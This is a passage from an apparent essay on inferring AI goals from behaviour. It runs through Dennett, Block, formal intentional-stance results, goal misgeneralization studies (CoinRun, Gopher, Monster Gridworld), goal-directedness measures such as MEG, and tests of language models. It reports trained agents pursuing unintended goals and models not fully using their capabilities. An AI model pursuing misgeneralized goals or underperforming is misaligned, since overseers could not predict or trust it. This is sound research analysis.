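Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives an example that is even closer to a perfect theory of generalization. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on next, and every other cell is off next. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, someone could arrange about 10^13 cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. A predictor could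 apply the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or could work out white's best move and expect white to play it. The second method takes far less work, but its prediction may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray patterns may drift in and break the machine.

### A fact about the network or a convenience for the observer

Dennett defines real patterns in terms of compression. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones. Listing the dots takes 900 bits. If nine dots break the pattern, specifying the position of each takes about ten bits, so the shorter description needs about 90 bits for the exceptions and a little more for the rule.

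This criterion limits how often an interpreter can excuse contrary behaviour as a failed attempt. Each death in the lava or pointless jump that the attributed goal doesn't explain is an exception that lengthens the description. With too many exceptions, attributing the goal no longer shortens the description.

By this standard, whether a goal compresses an agent's behaviour is an objective fact, but one about the agent's input-output function over some chosen range of situations. Other things compress that function too. "Keep moving right" does, and so do the network's parameters, which give every move exactly and take up much less space than a list of moves for every possible screen. A complete record of the training setup, including the random numbers, might be shorter still, but using it would mean repeating the training. The goal "reach the right end" is shorter than the parameters or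 the training record and much easier to use, but it sometimes gives the wrong prediction.

Dennett accepts that the choice between a simple description with many errors and a complicated one with few depends on how much errors harm the predictor and how much effort calculation takes. So his reply to Nozick succeeds only in part. The pattern really is in the network's function, and the Martians could overlook it. But the reason to describe the function by a goal, rather than by something longer and more accurate, still depends on the predictor's limits. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion that would depend less on the observer. It is based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is clearly present, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation.

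None of this shows that a network represents its goal internally. Dennett thinks it is beyond doubt that the intentional stance describes a real pattern in people's behaviour. He treats the claim that a similar pattern in their brains produces it as a separate one, which he expects to prove true in some version but insists needs separate evidence. Likewise, someone who predicts a network well by attributing a goal to it needs further evidence to conclude that the network represents that goal.

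### Thermostats and lookup tables

Dennett is willing to grant even a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But with a different sensor and switch, the same device could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so these states are hardly about heat. If engineers gave it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition would make it harder to use the device for anything else, and its beliefs would become more definitely about heat and about this room. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real beliefs begin.

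If he is right, having a goal is also a matter of degree. The classifier that calls any animal in snow a wolf is near the thermostat's end of the scale. Saying that it has the goal of detecting snow lets us predict hardly anything more than saying that it responds to snow. The CoinRun agent is further along the scale because it can get past many arrangements of obstacles, but its behaviour varies in too few ways to show whether its goal is to reach the end of the level, to reach the wall or just to move right.

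Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. He claims that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though one is fully intelligent and the other not at all. His example of the unintelligent system is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but only by looking up replies in a table that its programmers stored in advance. Block still accepts that Martians with psychological mechanisms very different from ours could be intelligent.

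His argument concerns intelligence, but one can construct a similar example for goals. To get the mouse to the cheese in a 121-cell grid with walls, one program might search for the shortest route. Another might look up the best move in a table with an entry for every arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese, about 10^40 in all. The two programs have the same input-output function, so a theory of generalization can't distinguish them, and on Dennett's account they have the same goal. In a 1988 abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's online database entry *Intentional Stance*, he counts as an intentional system any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts, "whatever its innards".

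Dennett could answer that nobody will ever build such a table. He points out that small increases in what a system must handle tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a compact system that copes with many situations must represent them economically. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence about the internals of systems that could actually exist. This doesn't refute Block, because he is asking what intelligence consists in, and a merely possible counterexample is enough for that purpose.

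The table gets round obstacles as well as the search does, so the two programs are equivalent for safety purposes until someone modifies either one. Changing one entry in the table changes one move, but changing the search's target changes the mouse's route in nearly every maze. So anyone who wants to know what further training will do to a system has a reason to look inside it, even if its present behaviour is perfectly predictable.

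### Two good interpretations of one system

Dennett's account also allows two different interpretations of a person to predict her behaviour equally well. He imagines that Brown and Jones each predict a woman called Ella by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their predictions mostly agree. When they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and the errors have no pattern that would help either of them improve. Brown might even predict that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right about something momentous, but Jones may have been right just as often overall, and each can treat their own failures as noise. Dennett concludes that both may have found real patterns, and that no deeper fact need settle which of them describes her real beliefs.

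Davidson considered this kind of indeterminacy harmless, like the choice between writing 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius. Dennett rejects the comparison because the choice of temperature scale never changes a prediction, whereas Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions.

The CoinRun agent is slightly better than a blind policy at reaching displaced coins, which can similarly be explained in two ways. The agent may be slightly attracted to coins, or it may be better at avoiding hazards. More cases where these explanations predict different behaviour would probably decide between them. Dennett thinks that for people, ties between radically different interpretations are negligible in practice, and he cites a comparison with codes, where the longer a message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions. The behaviour of a small agent in a simple game is like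 a short message, so ties should be more common in the toy systems used to study goal misgeneralization than in people.

### Consistency instead of prediction

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, formalise part of Dennett's idea, but they ask whether an interpretation is consistent with a system's internal dynamics, not how well it predicts behaviour. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem under uncertainty, with a hidden state that changes in response to actions, observations that give partial information about that state, and a reward that depends on the state and the action. Solving it means choosing actions that maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

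The system they interpret is a machine with an internal state m. It produces an output ω(m) and moves to a new state, possibly at random, each time it receives an input. An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map ψ, which assigns each internal state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states. These distributions serve as the machine's beliefs. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

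- When an input takes the machine from m to m′, the new belief ψ(m′) is what Bayes' rule gives for the old belief ψ(m), the machine's action and the input.
- The machine's output is always the best action for its current belief: ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is an optimal policy for the POMDP.

Biehl and Virgo prove that the beliefs of such a machine change exactly as the standard method of solving POMDPs requires, so its outputs solve the problem. They also show that such machines exist, using a problem that Edward Sondik analysed in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine outputs 2 if m is at least 0.1188, and 1 otherwise. If it starts at m = 0.5 and receives the input 2, m falls to 0.12 and the output is still 2. After a second input of 2, m is about 0.105 and the output changes to 1.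 This change can be described mechanically, as a number following a formula and crossing a threshold, or through the interpretation, as the machine changing its action after twice receiving evidence against hidden state 1.

A consistent interpretation doesn't have to be correct. The hidden states and rewards may exist only in the mathematics, and the machine never observes the rewards. The definition can therefore cover goal misgeneralization, since an agent can count as rational even if the problem attributed to it is not the one its designers set. But the definition places no constraint on what the machine does after an input that the POMDP treats as impossible. If someone interprets the CoinRun agent with a POMDP in which the coin is always at the right end, the interpretation remains consistent whatever the agent does when it sees the coin elsewhere, so it can't be used to predict behaviour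 in the off-distribution cases that matter most. The definition is also demanding, as it requires exact Bayesian updating and full knowledge of the machine's internal dynamics.

### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo formalise the intentional stance without using internal states in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), and give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Their basic object is a transducer, which has a probability distribution over its next output and becomes a new transducer after producing an output and receiving an input. A policy is a transducer that receives sensor values and produces actions. A teleo-environment is a transducer that receives actions and produces sensor values. It also produces a signal that the agent can't see, which is ⊤ for success and ⊥ for no success.

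A teleo-environment combines a goal with beliefs about how the world works, which may be false. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy makes it more likely that success occurs at least once. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, that teleo-environment is a permissible attribution for the policy.

McGregor and colleagues prove that a permissible attribution remains permissible after one updates the attributed beliefs on what the agent did and saw and on the assumption that success hasn't happened yet. They call this value-laden filtering. Suppose that an agent's first step has a 90% chance of bringing success and leading to environment X, and otherwise leads to environment Y without success. The agent can't tell X from Y. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y only action B would bring a first. An observer who knows what the agent has seen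 should be 90% confident that it is in X. But the optimal agent chooses B, because a second success is worth nothing. To interpret this choice as an attempt to succeed from now on, the observer has to attribute to the agent the belief that it is in Y. Another permissible attribution, in which success can occur only once, follows ordinary Bayesian updating.

The theorem can fail for agents with limited memory. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he takes the first, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best policy is to exit with probability ½ at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. For a version of this problem, McGregor and colleagues show that no attribution to the best memoryless policy updates by value-laden filtering.

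Two further results bear on whether optimality could serve as a bridge principle. Every policy has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, because every policy is optimal when success is certain whatever the agent does. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies, which are all optimal if the mixture is, so it cannot be the only optimal one. For any deterministic policy, one can construct a teleo-environment in which a single departure from it removes all remaining chance of success.

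So a deterministic version of the CoinRun agent has a permissible attribution under which its goal requires exactly the moves it makes. As with the lectern, the interpreter tailors the beliefs and desires to behaviour they already know. McGregor and colleagues conclude that their results call into question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, which challenges numerical measures that try to do so. They also acknowledge that their framework leaves out Dennett's central idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework determines which attributions are permissible but can't rank them, although they suspect that a better account of agents with limited memory and computation might make ranking possible.

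## Behavioural definitions and measures of having a goal

McGregor and colleagues proved that every policy is optimal for some goal, though the goal may be trivial, and their framework can't rank the goals that qualify. Other researchers have proposed definitions and numerical measures that use only a system's behaviour and its environment, but rule out some attributions of goals. They compare the behaviour with good performance of a task, with what a device without goals would do, with random choice, or with the best the system could do given its abilities. The choice of comparison affects which systems count as having a goal, and sometimes which goal they are said to have.

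### Doing a task well without extra tuning

Shah and colleagues start with a provisional definition of capability. A model is capable of task X in setting Y if someone could quickly tune it to do X well in Y, compared with how long it would take to learn X from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing X in Y if it does X well there without any tuning, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires to pursue it.

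On this account, goal misgeneralization occurs in a test setting if three conditions hold:

- The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires there.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The condition about capabilities excludes incompetence. If quick tuning could not get the CoinRun agent to reach displaced coins, running past them would be a capability failure.

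The definition also covers systems that learn without rewards. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. When a new expression had one or three unknowns, the model asked for each value and then answered. When there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?". Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

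Behaviour can be consistent with a range of goals. In the game Monster Gridworld, an agent gets one point for each apple it collects and loses one each time a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the shield and the monster instead. The best policy is to collect mainly shields while there are monsters and mainly apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present. In such short episodes, an agent that always prefers shields to apples does well, and so does one that prefers shields only while monsters remain. Agents with many intermediate preferences would also do well.

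They then tested the agent on episodes of 200 steps. After the first 25 steps, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, so the candidate goals recommend different actions. The agent kept collecting shields, and took more of them and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still collected some apples, so its goal was somewhere in the middle of the range. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, these two picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

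It's hard to name a task that the 25-step agent performs well in the long episodes. One could invent a task in which a shield is worth some fraction of an apple, choosing the fraction so that the agent scores well, but that would be fitting the goal to known behaviour. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring their examples to include a "non-trivial task" on which the model scores close to the optimum, though they don't define "non-trivial". Their definition also treats the classifier that detects snow as having a goal, because it detects snow well. To exclude such cases, one would have to compare the explanation that uses a goal with one that doesn't.

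### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues make that comparison, using a method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. An agent, in this method, pursues some reward function R. A device follows some fixed rule d that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each observation. The method takes a trajectory τ, which is a record of what a system did, and calculates how probable it is under each hypothesis:

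p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η(R) and η(d) are the prior probabilities of each reward function and each rule. Each sum is called a mixture because it averages over all the reward functions or all the rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. Unlike Shah and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require the policy to be capable of achieving the intended goal.

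The method also gives a posterior probability for each candidate goal:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R).

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid of squares. The candidate goals were to reach a particular square, with one candidate for each accessible square, or to reach the marked goal square wherever it was. They assumed that all candidates were equally probable beforehand, and that an agent makes a share ε of its moves at random and otherwise makes the best move for its goal. They averaged over every ε from 0 to 1. A device could observe only whether the square ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

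They then scripted four kinds of trajectory. In training conditions, the system takes the shortest path to a goal that never moves. A robust system takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is. A misgeneralising system goes to where the goal was in training. A system whose capabilities fail moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses a route it has memorised.

| Trajectories | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that the system is an agent |
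|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a more probable trajectory. The misgeneralizing trajectories are about e^15.9, or eight million, times more probable under the agent mixture. For the capability failure, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of a device. The logarithms are rounded, so the difference between 72 and 69 doesn't give exactly that ratio.

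The posterior over goals has the same ambiguity as CoinRun. While the marked goal stays in one place, "reach that square" and "reach the marked goal" reward the same trajectories. The two candidates start out equally probable, so they stay that way however many trajectories one records. If the marked goal then moves and the system still walks to the old square, the first candidate becomes far more probable than the second.

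This is an easy test, because no network learned these trajectories and the devices in the comparison couldn't observe their own position, so they would rarely reach a particular square from a random start. In CoinRun, the comparison might be much closer, because "move right and jump when something is in the way" is a simple device. Langosco and colleagues didn't calculate the mixtures for CoinRun, so it is unclear whether their best-known example meets their formal definition. They acknowledge that the method soon becomes intractable in complex environments and that useful priors over goals are hard to define.

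### How well a goal predicts decisions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure based on Dennett's view that goals are useful for prediction, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a utility function U, which scores outcomes, than by supposing that it chooses at random.

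To calculate it, one needs to know what behaviour to expect from a system that pursues U. Assuming perfect choices would be too strict, because a system can pursue a goal and still make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds as few further assumptions as possible. For a single decision, these policies have the form

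π*(d | s) = e^(β·U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ e^(β·U(d′, s)),

where s is what the system observes and U(d, s) is the expected utility of action d. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. A negative β describes a system that tends to choose badly by the standard of U.

The score of an actual policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max_π* E_π[Σ_D (log π*(D | s_D) − log(1/n_D))].

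The sum runs over the system's decisions D. For each decision, s_D is what the system observes and n_D is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The result is the accuracy of predictions made with the best-fitting level of competence, minus the accuracy of a random guess.

Suppose a mouse in the middle of a small grid sees whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The most accurate prediction gives the mouse an 80% chance of going to the cheese, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a decision with two options.

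MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the measure:

- Multiplying U by a number other than zero, or adding a constant, doesn't change the score.
- The score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log n_D over all decisions. It is zero for a random policy and reaches the maximum if the policy is the only optimal one.
- If the system's decisions have no causal influence on U, the score is zero.

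A simpler approach, which puts U into the formula for π* with β fixed at 1, lacks the first property. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with utilities twice as large. Doubling the utilities would therefore make the same mouse look more goal-directed, whereas in MEG halving β cancels the doubling.

Since longer tasks allow higher scores, MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random. They also point out that the measure is unsigned, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. One could make the score negative whenever the policy earns less utility than random choice.

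If the utility function is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. That function need not be the one that produced the behaviour, as one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments shows. They took the best policy for a grid with a cliff along one edge and replaced 10% of its moves with random ones. The resulting policy scored 2.4 with respect to the true reward, but 26.1 with respect to the best utility function that a small neural network could find. A likely reason is that under the formula for π*, mistakes are rarer the more utility they lose, whereas these random moves were just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere. Orseau and colleagues' method, which assumes random moves of this kind, might give a different answer.

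### From predicted moves to a goal

We can apply the formula for a single decision to a one-dimensional version of CoinRun. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor and moves right with probability 0.9, wherever the coin is. For the goal "right end", utility is +1 if it moves right and −1 if it moves left. For the goal "coin", utility is +1 if it moves towards the coin and −1 if it moves away.

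| Position of the coin | MEG for "right end" | MEG for "coin" | Signed MEG for "coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Equally often on either side | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Always on the left | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.37 |

The figure 0.37 is ln 2 + 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1. When the coin is always on the right, as in training, the two goals predict the same moves and get the same score. When the coin is equally often on either side, the agent moves towards it half the time, so the goal "coin" predicts no better than a random guess. "Right end" predicts as well as before, so the measure ranks it above "coin".

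In the row with the coin always on the left, every level is a separating case, but the unsigned scores are equal because consistently moving away from the coin is as predictable as consistently moving towards it. The signed version excludes "coin" but can't distinguish "right end" from "avoid the coin", since both score 0.37. Excluding both alternatives requires some levels with the coin on the left and some with it on the right. The proportions also matter, because "coin" still scores 0.22 if the coin is on the left in only one level out of ten.

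The posterior over reward functions is better in one respect, because Langosco and colleagues' version assumes that an agent is at worst random, never systematically wrong. If the coin is always on the left and an agent moves away from it 90% of the time, its moves are therefore more probable under "right end" than under "coin".

We have assumed the probability of 0.9 so far, but a theory of generalization could predict it. In the toy example of kernel regression, a larger s gave the end of the level more influence. With s = 3 and the end on the right, the output is 1 if the coin is also on the right and 0.8 if it is on the left. If +1 stands for a move to the right and −1 for a move to the left, an average of 0.8 means moving right 90% of the time. If the coin is equally often on either side, the model moves right in 95% of levels and towards the coin in 55%. "Right end" then scores 0.49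 and "coin" scores 0.005. With s = 1/3, the two scores swap.

This reasoning gets from a theory of generalization to a claim about a goal without running a single level with the coin on the left. The theory predicts the network's moves in cases that separate the two goals, and the measure serves as a bridge principle that connects those moves to goals. The measure is partly a convention, since MacDermott and colleagues chose the model of imperfect choice and the comparison with random guessing. But given those choices, we can calculate which of the two goals scores higher.

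The conclusion covers only the goals that somebody listed. In this corridor, no measurement could distinguish "reach the right end" from "make a rightward move", because the agent reaches the right end exactly when it moves right. Choosing the outcomes to score takes care, because with a sufficiently flexible class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring other variables, such as the agent's position. They note that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs, because that text consists of the model's actions.

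The score also depends on which situations the system reaches. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, such as moving the coin, might separate true goals from goals that merely correlate with them in one set of situations, but they leave this for future work.

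### How hard a system tries

A low MEG may mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random]).

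R_π is the score the model achieves on a task, R_random is the score from random actions, and R_best is the score that a system with the same relevant capabilities would achieve by using them fully. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs are 15 cm tall on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model builds a tower of 16.5 cm. Then GD = (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully. A value above 1 would mean the researchers had misjudged the model's abilities.

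The difficulty is finding R_best. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that break down into subtasks, and test each model on the subtasks separately. In the tower task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The model can take any number of measurements. The corresponding subtask is only to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record the model's errors on this subtask, then run 10,000 simulations. Each simulation adds errors of that kind to the true heights and selects the two blocks that appear tallest. The average height of the resulting towers is their estimate of R_best.

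In another task, the model is given the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. The subtasks test whether it can list possible arrangements, evaluate them and pick the best. A third task also requires the model to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose and a 20% chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia appears. The final task combines all of this with noisy measurement.

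In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most didn't make full use of their capabilities, especially on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without doing so. Two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers, which lowered their scores.

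The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this order also matched how readily the models rebuilt a tower of 15 blocks after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the same subtasks in one long conversation than on the whole task, so the length of the larger tasks wasn't the main reason for the shortfall.

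These models are old, and the study excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore weak evidence about current systems, and the method is of more lasting interest. The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. If a model doesn't fully try on the subtask either, R_best will be too low and GD too high.

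The method also measures goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given models other goals, such as keeping their answers short or finishing on time. A model that skips measurements might be pursuing one of those goals effectively. A low GD is therefore no evidence that a model lacks goals in general.

One could still choose between rival goals by applying the formula to more than one reward. If an agent can easily reach displaced coins but runs past them, its GD will be low for the coin and may be high for the right end. Such an agent would also meet Shah and colleagues' condition that it is capable of achieving the intended goal.

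### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of their objections concern cases in which a goal makes no difference to what a system should do. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. A stone that supposedly wants cheese but can't move is also behaving optimally. A third case replaces the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will end up in whichever way it goes.

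MEG handles all three cases in the same way. In the empty grid, the mouse's moves have no causal influence on whether it gets cheese, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may also handle the stone, which has only one option and therefore a maximum score of log 1 = 0. They are less sure about the black hole, because they think the answer depends on what it means to affect the utility. But MacDermott and colleagues' proof applies whenever all policies have the same expected utility, since the only policy on the list of predictions is then the random one and the score is zero. The score could be positive only if someone made the utility depend on something the mouse can change, such as how soon it falls in, so the result does depend to that extent on how someone models the situation.

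Rajcic and Søgaard add that in the empty grid, zero is also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed towards cheese. This is correct, but it is a minor problem if a score of zero means only that there is no evidence. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour can show whether a mouse likes cheese only if the grid contains cheese.

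Another possible reply, which Rajcic and Søgaard themselves mention, is to control for capability as Everitt and colleagues do. They think this could in theory handle the stone and the black hole, because the best possible behaviour would take the system's limits into account. In these cases, though, the best possible result is the same as the random one, so the formula for GD gives 0/0, which is undefined. That seems reasonable, since behaviour can't answer the question here. Controlling for capability is more useful in less extreme cases, such as a slow mouse that heads straight for the cheese but rarely arrives in time. The mouse looks indifferent if we judge it only by how often it gets the cheese, but comparing it with what a slow mouse could achieve shows that it is trying as hard as it can.

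### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. In general, if propositions p₁ to pₙ describe one goal, adding another proposition gives a narrower goal that may fit the same behaviour, such as winning a tennis match in under an hour rather than just winning it. Replacing a proposition with a similar one gives further candidates, such as a goal that buffalo cheese would also satisfy.

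MEG sometimes gives a higher score to a narrower goal than the one a policy was built to pursue. In the grid with the cliff, MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that were optimal for reaching any square in a goal region. When the region was a single square, the policy scored 37.8 with respect to the true reward. With four squares, the score fell to 18.9, because reaching a larger region is easier and so is weaker evidence of a goal. But the best utility function that the neural network found for the four-square policy scored 35.4. The policy consistently headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better.

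The measure is also biased towards immediate goals over remote ones. Suppose that the mouse's moves affect its hunger only by determining whether it gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse then scores at least as high for the cheese as for hunger, if one allows every utility function over each. Similarly, if an agent's actions affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, the agent scores at least as high for tomorrow's outcome as for next week's. This makes it easier to detect that a system has some goal, but a high score for tomorrow's outcome doesn't show that the agent has no further goal.

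In practice, one can look for a case in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. Offering cheese to a mouse that has just eaten can show whether it wants cheese or relief from hunger, and blocking the nearest squares can show whether the agent in the grid is trying to reach those squares or the whole region. Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the permeable wall worked this way. In another of their experiments, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. "Collect keys" seems a good description of its goal. But sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, so "move to anything that looks like a key"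 may be more accurate.

No series of experiments will rule out every refinement of a proposed goal, and the measures can compare only the candidate goals that someone has thought to include. How much this matters depends on the purpose. We can predict whether the CoinRun agent will run past a displaced coin without knowing whether its goal is to reach the wall or simply to keep moving right, but someone who plans to remove the wall needs to know which it is.

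### More than one agent

Rajcic and Søgaard's last group of objections concerns systems that respond to one another. They imagine two mice in the same grid. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and both decide at the same moment. Each decision affects the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's definition doesn't allow. If the mice compete for the cheese, each also has to work out the other's strategy. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Game theory has methods for such problems, but the calculation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Langosco and colleagues likewise acknowledge that systems of several agents don't fit easily into the division between agents and devices.

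The loop is easy to remove by having each mouse respond to the other's previous move, so that every arrow in the diagram points forward in time. One can then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate MEG as usual. The strategic problem remains, because the score applies only while the second mouse keeps that policy. If the second mouse learns to expect the bluff, the first mouse's environment changes and its behaviour may change too. For AI systems that constantly adapt to people and other systems, a score from a fixed test environment could soon be out of date.

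Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This is a fair description of MEG, and MacDermott and colleagues say themselves that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. But once researchers specify the variables, the candidate goals and the range of situations, anyone who calculates the score correctly will get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to the measures in suitable settings, as long as researchers make these assumptions explicit.

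For safety testing, Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to place agents in realistic simulations with other agents and observe their behaviour, without attributing goals to them. Such simulations could reveal many separating cases that nobody had thought of. But a simulation covers only the situations that someone runs, and they acknowledge that people may later use agents in ways that today's simulations don't include. To predict behaviour in those situations, researchers would still need either a theory of generalization that covers them or an attributed goal that has yielded good predictions so far.

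## What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves undetermined

Every behavioural measure of goals relies on an assumption about how goals lead to actions. MEG, for example, uses a formula that relates an action's utility to how often the system chooses it. Without some such assumption, behaviour doesn't determine a goal, even if a theory of generalization predicts the network's response to every possible input. A goal doesn't determine behaviour in new situations either, because what a system does also depends on what it believes. Researchers have proved versions of both claims.

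### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with a policy or a record of actions and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists work on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two literatures.

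Economists call a model "reduced-form" if it only summarises behaviour, and "structural" if it tries to infer the preferences and beliefs behind it. This is close to the difference between an input-output function and a goal attribution, and economists want structural models for a similar reason. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so past sales can't directly show what Danes would do if the tax were much lower. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to calculate the effects of other rates. This works only because the model assumes that people choose rationally given their beliefs.

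In the simplest version of inverse reinforcement learning, an environment has a finite number of states, and the reward R gives a number for each one. For every action a, a matrix P_a gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. P_π is the corresponding matrix for an agent that follows the policy π, I is the identity matrix, and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Ng and Russell proved that π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

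(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. The inequality therefore means that the agent can't increase this total by taking action a once and then returning to π. Many rewards usually satisfy these conditions, and R = 0 always does.

### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

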